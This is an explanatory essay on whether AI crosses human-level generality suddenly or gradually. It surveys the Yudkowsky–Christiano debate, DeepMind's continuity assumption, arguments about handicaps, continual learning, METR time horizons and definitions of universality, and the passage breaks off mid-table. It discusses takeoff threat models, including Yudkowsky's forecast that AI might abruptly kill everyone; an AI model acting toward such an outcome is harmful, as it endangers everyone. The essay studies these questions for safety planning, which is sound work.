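# Whether AI capability crosses human-level generality suddenly or gradually

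## What it means for AI to reach human-level generality suddenly or gradually

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Researchers disagree about exactly where that threshold lies, and since at least 2008 they have also disagreed about whether AI will cross it suddenly or gradually. The *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to transforming the world. In a *fast takeoff*, AI systems stay useful but limited for years, then one becomes able to do nearly everything within a short time, with little warning from weaker systems. In a *slow takeoff*, systems of middling generality arrive well before fully general ones and are already transforming the economy when those appear.

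The speed of the transition matters mostly because it affects how much warning people get and how long they have to act on it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a long Astral Codex Ten blog post about the dispute, describes both cases. In a slow takeoff, people can test systems that fall a little short of human level, see how they behave, and involve governments before the situation becomes desperate. The disadvantage is that many companies and states compete, and nobody in particular controls the process. In a fast takeoff, conventional wisdom may still put transformative AI thirty years away on the day it arrives. Any method for keeping it safe has to be ready by then, and the people who develop that method will have had nothing like the real system to test it on. The one advantage is that whoever builds the first such system controls the process and might be careful.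 Someone who expects a slow takeoff therefore has reason to work on steering government and corporate policy, while someone who expects a fast one has more reason to get the technical details right in advance.

Whether the change is sudden or gradual also matters to AI developers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's researchers plan to prevent severe harm. The researchers think that if AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

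### Generality and the human level

Generality is the range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, that a system can do or learn to do. Great skill at one task adds almost nothing to it. For example, Shah and colleagues report that the best chess program of 2024 had a rating of 3643, compared with 2882 for the strongest human player on record, but the program could only play chess.

"Human level" is harder to define, because a definition must specify which humans and which tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, treats AGI as a family of related concepts. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of most economically valuable work. Some surveys have defined it as performing most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A stricter definition requires AI to match or beat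 the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. The DeepMind plan uses an intermediate standard, a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

The choice of definition can shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116.

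AI improves unevenly, so a system can be far above human level at some tasks and well below it at others. People often call this jaggedness. "A Definition of AGI" attempts to score AI systems on ten domains of human cognition, using a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with severe gaps in areas such as long-term memory. A system with such a profile may have no single date on which it reaches "human level". Human-level generality is therefore best understood as the ability to do, or learn to do, about as wide a variety of things as a capable person can.

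Whether AI reaches human-level generality suddenly or gradually depends on how quickly its generality increases near that level and on what the systems just short of it can do. Even gradual progress crosses a threshold at some particular moment, so crossing it at a particular moment does not make the transition sudden.

### Ability, usefulness and impact

The debate over whether AI progress is sudden or gradual involves three different quantities that people easily confuse. *Ability* is what a system can do, *usefulness* is what that is worth to its users, and *impact* is what the system changes in the world.

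In a published discussion with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who has long argued for a fast takeoff, gives an example that distinguishes ability, usefulness and impact. Suppose an AI system designs a vaccine in an hour, when the job used to take a day. Its ability has improved a great deal. Its usefulness has improved somewhat, since a laboratory saves most of a day on each design and might pay for that. The impact is close to nothing, because design is no longer the main source of delay and patients still wait for the later steps.

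The gap between ability and impact can last a long time. Factories in the United States adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Sarma and colleagues cite this precedent when they distinguish the first existence of a capability from its deployment and from the transformation of society. They doubt that AI will take as long, because software spreads over networks almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough system might help with its own deployment. Still, a large change in ability might not show up in economic statistics at first, and high test scores alone would not establish that society has been transformed. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* therefore define two takeoff speeds, one for how quickly AI improves around human level and one for how quickly its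 impact on the world grows.

### Sudden by what measure

The simplest way to tell a sudden transition from a gradual one is by how long it takes. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports that he measures this "takeoff" from when a machine reaches human-level general intelligence to when a machine is radically superintelligent, meaning far beyond human ability. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely and did not rule out a slow one.

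Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, also define takeoff speed by how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it, but they use different thresholds. They count a takeoff of months as fast and one of years as slow. A three-year takeoff is therefore "moderate" to Bostrom and "slow" to Cotton-Barratt and Ord, even if they agree on what happens. A more serious drawback is that both definitions measure only from human level onward, which leaves out the earlier years, when any warning would have to come.

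Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that the main disagreement about takeoff speed concerns what happens before anyone has a superintelligent AI. He proposed a test based on world output, the total value of what the world economy produces. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise.

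World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. The word "complete" in the test means that the four years must end before the year of doubling begins. Otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, because any four-year interval that contains the year of doubling also shows a doubling, provided the economy did not shrink in the other three years. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year for four years and then doubles in the fifth has a fast takeoff, because it grew by only about 13 percent over the first four. An economy that grows by 10, 15, 25 and 30 percent and then doubles in the fifth year has a slow takeoff, because it slightly more than doubled over the first four.

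That second economy went from nearly ordinary growth to doubling every year in about five years. Most people would not call this slow, and Christiano did not mean slow in that ordinary sense. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes him as expecting a gap of "years rather than months or decades" between AI strong enough to produce growth of, say, 50 percent a year and AI strong enough for 100 percent. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports a similar forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expects AI to go from doing 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them in about three years, and to become markedly superhuman within another year. Davidson considers "slow takeoff" a misnomer for this, and the blog compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

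Christiano also argued that a slow takeoff means AI has a *larger* impact on the world, sooner. If superintelligent AI arrives in the same year either way, the world looks fairly normal until just before that year in a fast takeoff, whereas in a slow takeoff weaker systems have already been transforming it for some time.

Yudkowsky called this wording "disingenuous". He pointed out that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects later than he does, counting from the present. The two sides don't agree on the year in which superintelligence becomes reachable, because that depends on how they think intelligence scales. On the graph he thinks correct, the slow-takeoff line starts to rise a little before the fast-takeoff line peaks, and peaks later itself. He has a point about the forecasts people actually hold, but Christiano's statement is still true of any two paths with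 the same end date. The interval that matters for warning is the one between the first very large effects and the arrival of the most powerful systems, and it is the same however the two curves are lined up.

Yudkowsky also has a deeper objection, about what world output can measure. In the Yudkowsky and Christiano transcript, he says he expects output to stay on its usual course until AI abruptly kills everyone, because regulation and slow adoption would keep earlier systems from affecting the statistics. AI might drive cars well several years before the end, for example, but regulators might not have allowed it on the roads. He was therefore happy to predict that no four-year doubling of output would come first. The test can fairly distinguish the two forecasts, but it measures AI's impact, so one has to be careful about inferring ability from it. If he is right about regulation, the result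 could be "fast" even though ability, and generality with it, had climbed quite steadily throughout.

### Smooth in inputs, abrupt in time

Shah and colleagues measure AI capability directly against the inputs to AI development, which are the computation, data and research effort that developers use. Their plan depends on an assumption they call *approximate continuity*, that general AI capabilities scale fairly smoothly and predictably with these inputs, without large jumps relative to them. They do not assume that capabilities will grow smoothly over calendar time.

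The two can differ greatly. Suppose, for example, a system's general ability, on some scale, rises by ten points whenever inputs grow tenfold.

| Time | Inputs (start = 1) | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 20 |
| Year 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Year 4 | 100 | 40 |
| Year 6 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Year 7 | 10,000,000 | 90 |

Ability follows the same rule in relation to inputs throughout, so anyone who had worked out the rule by year 4 could have calculated the last row, given the inputs. Over time, however, ability rises five points a year for six years and then forty points in one year. If human-level generality lies at 80, AI reaches it during that last year, while people who had extrapolated from the dates alone would have expected it around year 12. A ten-thousandfold rise in inputs within a year is extreme, but people take milder versions seriously because AI systems might take over AI research and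 so multiply the research effort.

Approximate continuity lets developers test their safety methods on each generation of systems and prepare for the next few rounds of scaling, without having to be ready for arbitrarily powerful AI. In the invented case, developers could still test systems at 60 and 70 before reaching 80, but they would have about three months for each. Shah and colleagues reply that AI would by then be doing much of the safety work too, so the effort put into preparation would grow along with everything else. That may be so, but it requires AI that is good enough at safety research and trustworthy enough to be given it, at a time when people have the least time to check.

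The assumption allows for surprises that meet three conditions. They must *not be too large*, meaning that a system does not go from completely unable to reliably able to do a task in one jump. They must *not be too frequent*, so that developers can deal with them at reasonable expense. And they must *not be too general*. A sudden gain in one narrow ability is tolerable because weaknesses elsewhere will probably limit what the system can accomplish with it. If human-level generality arrived as a jump relative to inputs, it would violate this last condition almost by definition.

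### The course of the debate

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the question before blog readers in 2008. Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with inventions building on one another over decades and no single moment of change. Yudkowsky expected the change to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Hanson also thought that the first such AIs would be uploaded human brains. That looked less and less likely as machine learning advanced, and Christiano took over the gradual side of the argument. His post of 24 February 2018 addressed the arguments for a fast takeoff one by one, including the idea that AI is like a handicapped human whose handicap is shrinking to nothing. On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a mostly hostile running commentary on the post, and the two then talked on a chat server. *MIRI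 conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* calls their positions "soft" and "hard" takeoff, meaning slow and fast. Although Christiano argued for a slow takeoff, he still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten.

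## The argument that AI is like a human with a shrinking handicap

In one argument for a fast takeoff, weak AI is like a human with a handicap. It might forget what it learned last week or lose track of long tasks, but it is otherwise much like a person, and engineers reduce the handicap year by year. Once the handicap is gone, the AI can learn whatever a person can. At some point it must therefore have crossed the *universality threshold*, the supposed level above which a system can, given time, learn anything a human can, and the takeoff begins at that point.

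Christiano set out this argument in four sentences of *Takeoff speeds*, which Yudkowsky and Christiano reproduce, and rejected it in the next paragraph. The list below breaks the argument into steps. The sixth is a premise he left unstated.

1. A weak AI is like a human with a handicap.
2. The handicap shrinks as AI improves, and eventually it reaches zero.
3. An AI with no handicap is above the universality threshold.
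4. Today's AI is below the threshold.
5. So AI crosses the threshold at some moment in between.
6. A system above the threshold is worth vastly more than one just below it.
7. So a fast takeoff starts at the moment of crossing.

### Which steps hold

If AI is below the threshold now and will be above it later, it follows almost trivially that AI crosses it at some moment. A child who is 120 centimetres tall at seven and 170 at seventeen first reached 150 on some particular day, whether she grew steadily or in spurts. This step does not depend on comparing AI to a handicapped human. Someone who accepts that there is a threshold, and that AI will one day match people, can deny a future crossing only by holding that it has already happened. Christiano came close to that view in 2018, when he thought that people could already build universal AIs if they tried, but that the results would be too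 slow for anyone to bother.

But an AI might cross the threshold before its handicap reaches zero. A student who reads at half the usual speed can still earn a physics degree, though it takes her longer. If people are above the threshold, then an AI with no handicap is too, but a slow, expensive or error-prone AI with a 30 percent handicap might also be above it. The first five steps don't establish where the crossing lies between today's handicap and none.

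They also don't establish that the crossing matters. A child's passing 150 centimetres matters if that is the minimum height for a fairground ride, but not otherwise. The argument needs the premise about value to get from a crossing to a takeoff. Suppose, for example, that developers build five systems in succession, with handicaps of 40, 20, 10, 5 and 0 percent, and that a system fully equal to a human is worth 100.

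| Handicap (percent) | Value if proportional to ability | Value if the threshold is at zero handicap | Value if the threshold is at 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| 10 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| 5 | 95 | 1 | 95 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The five systems are the same in every column. If value is proportional to ability, the last improvement adds 5 to a system that was already worth 95, which would not count as a takeoff. If a system is worth almost nothing until its handicap is gone, the same improvement multiplies its value by a hundred, and people who had watched only the value of AI would have had no warning. The last column also has a jump, from 1 to 80, but it comes three systems earlier, and progress after it is unremarkable. If the threshold lay at a handicap of 90 percent, the first universal system would be worth only about 10. So the argument depends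 on systems becoming universal late, when everything else about them is already close to human level. Christiano himself replies that designers who want useful systems will make them universal early if universality is valuable, which is a reason to doubt that the crossing would come late.

I should think the weakest part of the picture is the idea of a single handicap at all.

The size of the handicap alone doesn't determine which column of the table applies. A handicap of 5 percent could mean that the AI works at 95 percent of human speed, which would make it worth about 95. It could also mean that the AI makes a serious mistake in one job out of twenty and gives no sign of it, in which case somebody has to check all twenty and the AI might be worth very little.

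Real systems are also uneven. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review of eleven arguments for a jump by the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of self-driving cars, which may be far better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere. Similarly, the first AI to reach human level at everything would be well above it at most things, because its weakest ability would reach that level last. This unevenness is a better reason to expect something dramatic at the end than a uniform handicap is. But AI Impacts points out that the same thing should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, and that large jumps in technology are rare.

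### What proponents wrote

An opponent wrote this version of the argument, and it would be unfair to treat it as the considered view of people who expect a fast takeoff. None of the eleven arguments in the AI Impacts review is quite the same as the shrinking-handicap argument.

Yudkowsky, the obvious person to defend this argument, did not adopt it when he answered Christiano's passage in 2021. He did not think of AI as a defective human. In his view, systems like GPT-3 had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality" because they covered a wide range of problems while being less intelligent than a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky and Christiano also record his suggestion that an AI might already have great powers of this shallow kind when it first becomes universal. When early humans began to think deeply, they could not write code, do exact arithmetic or access the contents of their own memories. An AI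 might be able to do all of these things from the start. This contradicts the argument's first premise, but it makes the crossing more alarming, since a general intelligence would have abilities far beyond human ones as soon as it emerged.

The closest precedent for the premise about value is a lecture that I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, gave at IBM in December 1958. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be "really useful" until it was near "the critical size". He thought there would then be only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He expected an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one.

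Good thought it probable that weaker machines would be useless, but he gave no argument for this. He made an exception for programs that simulate intelligence on general-purpose computers, and he wanted more work on these because they would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. AI has mostly developed as this kind of software. ChatGPT's early users evidently found it useful, even though it was far from able to design its successor.

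In 1962 the scientist B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good (1966) conceded that a machine of merely ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. On this view, machines are still uneconomical when their handicap reaches zero, and the great increase in their value comes later, when they are better than people at designing machines.

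Yudkowsky's own threshold is also about self-improvement. *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky 2008) suggested that an AI might make a huge jump in intelligence after it reached "some threshold of criticality". *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) explains the analogy with nuclear physics, where the term comes from. In a pile of uranium, each neutron leads on average to *k* further neutrons. The reaction dies away if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one. The first pile to pass that point, in Chicago in December 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. For an AI, the corresponding number is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement the AI gets by using its improved abilities to improve itself.

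The return need not reach one when AI equals humans. Yudkowsky describes a scenario in which people can build an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann and life goes on much as before, because the easy discoveries are gone, millions of such AIs accomplish only slightly more than one, and humans are cheaper. In that scenario, the handicap has reached zero without a takeoff. In a second scenario, which he attributes roughly to Hanson, the return is a little above one. Each human-equivalent AI adds a tiny share to the world's research effort, and growth speeds up gradually. An explosion follows only if the return is well above one and comes quickly, for instance because the AI can rewrite its own software without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky thinks this last case is the likely one, but he bases his argument on the returns on intelligence in human evolution, and it doesn't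 depend on AI reaching parity with humans. An AI that was very good at AI research but poor at most human jobs might pass his threshold before reaching parity.

According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom thought that AI might become very easy to improve if developers found "a single last key insight" when much else was ready. If one missing piece were the only remaining handicap, a system could stay nearly worthless until somebody supplied it. A reader in the discussion objected that this only moves the problem, since one would then have to explain why an algorithm would fail to work at all until it suddenly works. The objection seems right to the extent that Bostrom describes a possibility, and showing that AI is really in that position takes separate evidence.

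Human level itself does matter in one argument. People do most of the world's work, so an AI that goes from slightly worse than a person to slightly better might suddenly win a great deal of it. AI Impacts call this the human-competition threshold. They answer that people differ widely in skill and that how AI compares with them varies by task, so AI would overtake different people at different times. They would reconsider if the human range turned out to be very narrow on some dimension that matters everywhere. Yudkowsky had argued for something like this, saying that a village idiot and Einstein are close together on any scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees. Even so, the difference between the two would matter to an employer choosing between them.

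### Unhobbling and the drop-in remote worker

An argument much like the shrinking handicap appeared in 2024, this time from a proponent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that AI models have abilities they cannot use because they are "hobbled". A model that has to answer a hard mathematics problem immediately will do badly, as a person would. If it can write out its reasoning first, it does much better, with little or no change to what it knows. Aschenbrenner called such improvements *unhobbling*. He expected further ones to let models learn the background of a job as a new employee does, work on a problem for weeks, and use a computer as a person does. The result would be a *drop-in remote worker*, an AI that a company could take on much as it hires a remote employee.

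Aschenbrenner thought that the economic value of AI might then jump. To get much out of a hobbled model, companies have to reorganise their work, which is slow. They don't have to do this for a drop-in worker. If it arrives before companies have finished adapting to the weaker models, they go from using AI a little to using it a great deal. He cautiously described the jump as plausible and "somewhat" discontinuous. His argument supports the premise about value without relying on a universality threshold, because the jump comes from the difficulty of fitting AI into a company.

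The main difficulty with this argument is that nobody has to replace a worker all at once. AI Impacts make this point about jumps in general, arguing that people can usually combine a new technology with human labour, at some loss of efficiency, as drivers already do with computer navigation. Suppose a job consists of twenty steps of equal length, and AI does the steps it can do at negligible cost. With a handicap of 40 percent, it does twelve of them, and a person who does the other eight can finish two and a half jobs in the time one used to take. When the AI can do nineteen steps, the person can finish twenty jobs in that time. Most of the world would notice the increase well before AI could do the last step. The last step still matters, because after it human time no longer limits output.

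If handing work back and forth takes the person as much time as ten steps in every job, output per person rises by only 11 percent when the AI does twelve steps, and slightly less than doubles when it does nineteen. When the AI does the last step too, the handover disappears and nearly all the gain comes at once. Aschenbrenner's jump depends on how much time it takes to share work with a partial system. That surely varies by task. Navigation is easy to separate from steering, but AI Impacts admit that a human driver cannot use the fast reactions of a computer that cannot drive safely.

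The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputed the other half of the explanation in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He thought large companies were failing to transform their work with language models because it was hard to get humanlike labour out of the models, not because managers were too set in their ways. If he is right, existing systems are held back by something they cannot yet do, and companies would gain little more from them by reorganising faster.

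### Continual learning

Patel thinks the missing ability is *continual learning*, which means getting better at a job by doing it. A human employee is often of little use in the first months but becomes valuable by picking up context and learning from small failures. A language model starts each session much as it started the last. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes, which could never be good enough to play from.

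He expected a very large jump in the value of AI when developers solve this. Many copies of one AI would work across the economy, each learning its own job, and they could pool what they learned in a way that people cannot. One system would in effect learn every job at once, and it might become superintelligent quite quickly without any further advance in its algorithms.

Patel's argument has the same form as the shrinking-handicap argument, except that it names one specific defect. But most of the jump Patel expects comes from copies of the AI pooling their experience. Suppose an AI's output at some job starts at 40 and rises by 10 for each month of experience it can retain, up to 100. Its output is 50 if it retains one month, 70 if it retains three, and 100 if it retains six, so it reaches human level gradually. If a thousand copies can combine their experience, however, they gain more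 than eighty years of it in a single month. The jump would be much smaller if an AI learned on the job exactly as a person does but couldn't merge what its copies knew.

Patel himself expected broken forms of continual learning to appear before any that worked as well as a person's, because companies have strong reasons to release partial versions early. By December 2025 he was comparing the problem to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. GPT-3 showed that ability in 2020, and developers were still improving it years later. Progress of this kind would make the change much less sudden, though capability could still rise steeply once pooling works well.

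Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that the defect is so decisive. He told Patel in a 2026 interview that very broad training, combined with the ability to take in a lot of text at once, might be enough even if the defect remains. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is closer to Patel's view. It suggests that poor long-term memory and continuous learning may be holding AI back in a way that they never held back humans, and that something might "click" once developers fix them. But it presents this as a "maybe" and says that any of a dozen other factors could be the missing piece.

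### An unlimited time horizon

The last of these arguments is based on the *time horizon* of AI systems, which the research organisation METR tracks. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the system completes at a stated success rate. *If Anyone Builds It* observes that this figure has grown roughly exponentially for several years. The argument is that people can carry out projects of any length, so an AI that equals them must have no upper limit on its time horizon. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so if AI is ever to equal people, the curve has to become steeper than an exponential and go to infinity at some finite date.

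The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used this reasoning in the timelines forecast that accompanied its scenario *AI 2027* (2025). In one version of the forecast, to which the group gave substantial weight, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time *D*, infinitely many doublings take *D*(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10*D*. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon therefore becomes infinite after forty months. The table shows how the horizon grows for a system that starts at one hour.

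| Time horizon | Months needed if every doubling takes 4 months | Months needed if each doubling is 10 percent shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 30 | 22 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 44 | 27 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 57 | 31 |
| No limit | Never | 40 |

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal objected, among other criticisms of the forecast, that a curve of this kind reaches infinity on a date that hardly depends on how capable AI is at the start. The arithmetic supports this. If the system in the table began with a horizon of one minute instead of one hour, it would reach a working year about six months later, and it would still reach infinity after forty months. With a constant doubling time, the same change would delay reaching a working year by two years. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the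 assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last, and titotal found little in the data or in theory to support that assumption.

The forecasters' second reason for expecting faster doublings is better. A person who can manage a project for a month has already learned to plan, keep records and notice mistakes, and may need few new skills to manage one for a year. Going from a month to a year might then be easier for an AI than going from an hour to a day. This makes faster doublings plausible for a while, but it doesn't establish a date when the horizon becomes infinite.

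It is also doubtful that a human has an infinite time horizon on METR's measure, as the forecasters acknowledged. The measure is based on success at tasks, and people fail more often at long tasks than at short ones. A professional with a 1 percent chance of ruining a project in each hour of work will complete half of all 69-hour projects, so her time horizon at a 50 percent success rate is 69 hours. An AI that equalled her would have the same horizon. For the limit to disappear, the hourly risk of failure would have to fall toward zero as a project went on. This may happen for people who check and repair their work, but being human does not guarantee it.

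One could instead define the horizon as the longest task at which an AI does as well as a person. By that definition, an AI that matched people at every length would have an unlimited horizon. But this measure can jump even when the AI improves gradually. Suppose an AI's chance of ruining a project falls from 4 percent an hour to 2 percent and then to 1 percent, which is also a human professional's rate. Its success rate on a forty-hour project rises from 20 to 45 to 67 percent, but its horizon relative to the professional stays close to zero until the last improvement and then becomes unlimited.

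## Whether generality has a threshold

The shrinking-handicap argument assumes that a system becomes universal at some level of ability. But people use "universal" for at least four different properties, and a system can have one without the others. The argument depends on a property that a system either has or lacks, that AI doesn't have yet, and that is very valuable as soon as a system gets it. A property that meets all three conditions is hard to find.

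### Four meanings of "universal"

*Computational universality* is the only one of the four with an exact definition. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. He showed that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape contains a description of that machine. A system is computationally universal, or *Turing-complete*, if it can also imitate any such machine, given enough time and memory. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, it can therefore carry out any calculation that a person could do by following step-by-step instructions.

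A system is either Turing-complete or not, and some very simple systems are. One is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so eight rules cover every case. With a long enough row and the right starting pattern, the cells can carry out any computation, though doing so would be impractical.

*Explanatory universality*, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch, is the ability to understand anything that anyone could understand. Deutsch calls people "universal explainers". According to DYEL's *Universal explainers*, a short online definition, this means that anyone could explain or grasp whatever another person can, given enough time and background knowledge. People differ in speed and memory but not in what they could eventually understand. Deutsch also makes a larger claim, according to the website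 Fourmilab's summary of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, that humans can in principle explain everything, if necessary by building instruments and computers to help them.

Deutsch also thinks that systems which improve gradually can become universal all at once, which he calls the "jump to universality". One of his examples is writing numbers. People who used Roman numerals needed new symbols as their numbers grew. With ten digits and the rule that a digit's position determines its value, they could write any whole number. This was a small change to the notation, and it would have made little difference to someone who only used small numbers.

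In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano distinguished ways of thinking that eventually stop improving from those capable of open-ended learning, which keep improving, perhaps by designing better successors, and eventually reach any level of ability. He thought that some humans are clearly above the threshold between the two and that chimpanzees and young children are probably below it.

*Full job coverage* is the ability to do any job a human can do. Employers care about this ability, and many definitions of AGI are close to it.

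| Meaning of "universal" | Early stored-program computer | Chimpanzee | Average human | Current language model with tools and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational universality | Yes, with enough memory | Perhaps, with training | Yes, with pencil and paper | Yes, with enough memory |
| Explanatory universality | No | No | Yes, according to Deutsch | Disputed |
| Open-ended learning | No | Probably not | Unclear for one person alone | Disputed |
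| Full job coverage | No | No | No | No |

The Manchester Baby, which in June 1948 became the first electronic computer to run a program from its own memory, could store 32 instructions or numbers. Its first program took 52 minutes to find the largest proper factor of 262,144. With unlimited memory, a machine of this design could run any program that a modern computer can, including a language model. But this universality made very little practical difference by itself. Computers became useful because engineers made them faster and cheaper and gave them more memory, and because people wrote programs for them. Universality did help in the long run, since one design could serve every purpose and any gain in speed helped all its users.

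Some universal Turing machines need only about two dozen rules. A chimpanzee that learned to follow these rules without mistakes, moving tokens along a very long row, would be computationally universal, but it would understand no more physics than before.

The average human fails the test of full job coverage, although the test uses humans as its standard. Few people could become both heart surgeons and research mathematicians, and most could become neither. An AI that passed would have a far wider range than any person. Open-ended learning is also hard to attribute to one individual, because humanity has kept learning for thousands of years through writing, teaching and a steady supply of new people.

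*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a blog post about Deutsch's ideas, derives explanatory universality from the Church–Turing thesis, presumably because the brain is a physical system and a universal computer could therefore imitate it. But that shows only that *some* program would let a computer explain things. The Manchester Baby, for example, was universal in Turing's sense but had no such program.

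The condition "given enough time" also allows for huge differences in learning speed. Suppose an expert needs 10,000 hours to master a field, and another mind learns a hundred times more slowly. It needs a million hours, or 500 working years. Deutsch could call both minds universal, but employers would not treat them alike. A system could pass his threshold and still be worth almost nothing for a long time, until it became faster or cheaper.

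### The case for all or nothing

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a blog post defending the most pessimistic views on AI safety, argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. It also argues that systems without general intelligence cannot transform the world, however impressive they look.

One argument about whether generality has a threshold starts from two precedents. Turing-completeness shows that an important capacity can be all or nothing. Probability theory shows that sometimes there is only one correct way to do something, since a few modest requirements for consistent reasoning lead to a single set of rules.

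The main argument is that every general intelligence needs the same capacity to form and use any abstraction. A mind is far smaller than the world, so it has to think in abstractions, or summaries, such as treating thousands of traders as a market or a long sequence of chess moves as a strategy. Markets don't behave like traders, and nobody can know in advance what rules the next kind of summary will follow. A mind that can cope with any environment therefore can't be limited to a fixed set of abstractions. People seem to have this capacity, using pen and paper when they run out of memory.

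On this view, language models have an enormous fixed stock of abstractions and cannot make new ones. If someone tells a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2, although the word almost certainly never appeared as a variable in its training data. The author argues that the model learned a template for how variables work during training and merely fits the new name into it. More abstract templates let it do mathematics or literary analysis in the same way. The stock covers nearly every concept that people have written about, so it is very hard to find a question that shows the model cannot make new abstractions.

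That makes the claim hard to test, as the author admits. One could train a model on everything people knew up to some date and see whether it makes the discoveries of the following years. The author replies that over a short interval the model might succeed by combining existing ideas, while over eighty years most humans would fail too. A critic in the comments suggested removing a single field, such as complexity theory, from the training data and then giving the model the problems that led people to invent it. This looks like a better test, because the missing ideas could be modest ones that an ordinary researcher might find, though it would be hard to remove every trace of them.

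The critic agreed that universality is binary but did not expect a jump, because a yes-or-no property can depend on quantities that rise smoothly. If what a model learns becomes steadily more complex and general, the model may become universal at a certain level, but it will be only slightly better just after that point than just before. The critic thought it plausible that language models had already passed that point.

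Another reader drew a different conclusion from the Turing analogy. The threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low, and there is no higher threshold of that kind. If intelligence is similar, neural networks of the 1990s may already have passed the threshold, and all progress since then has come from scale. The author answered that in that case the hand-written AI programs of the last century should have worked. On this view, general intelligence needs a critical mass of learned concepts before it can start. That is a fair reply to the idea of a very low threshold, but a mind that needs a large store of learned concepts seems like it would improve gradually as the store grows.

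The author has another reason to expect a jump. A system below the threshold can improve its ideas only with outside help, from experiments or more training, while a system above it can keep building new abstractions from its earlier ones. The critic replied that other feedback loops, such as AI helping people build better AI, will already be running by then, and saw no reason why the new loop should be much stronger.

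The disagreement is partly about how much a mind can discover by thinking about existing data. The author suspects it can discover a great deal, because AI systems already predict how proteins fold better than any method people worked out by hand. This example shows that scientists had not extracted everything from their data, but the systems that extracted more were narrow and fell below the author's own threshold for generality.

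The author allows that an AI could cross the threshold without immediately becoming powerful. Humans with modern brains were hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before they built civilisations. An AI's general reasoning might likewise have little computing power at first, and simpler habits might usually override it. The author fears a fast rise because developers have already put so much computation and training into models that lack general reasoning. If that ability appeared in such a model, it might go from negligible to far beyond human level within a few steps of one training run. As in the shrinking-handicap argument, the jump depends on AI crossing the threshold late, when it already has huge resources.

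### Sharp results from smooth changes

A gradual improvement can look like a threshold because of the same arithmetic that links a worker's hourly risk of failure to her time horizon. Suppose a system must get every step of a task right, and it gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then completes a task of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*.

| Reliability per step | 10-step task | 100-step task | 1,000-step task |
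|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% | Practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
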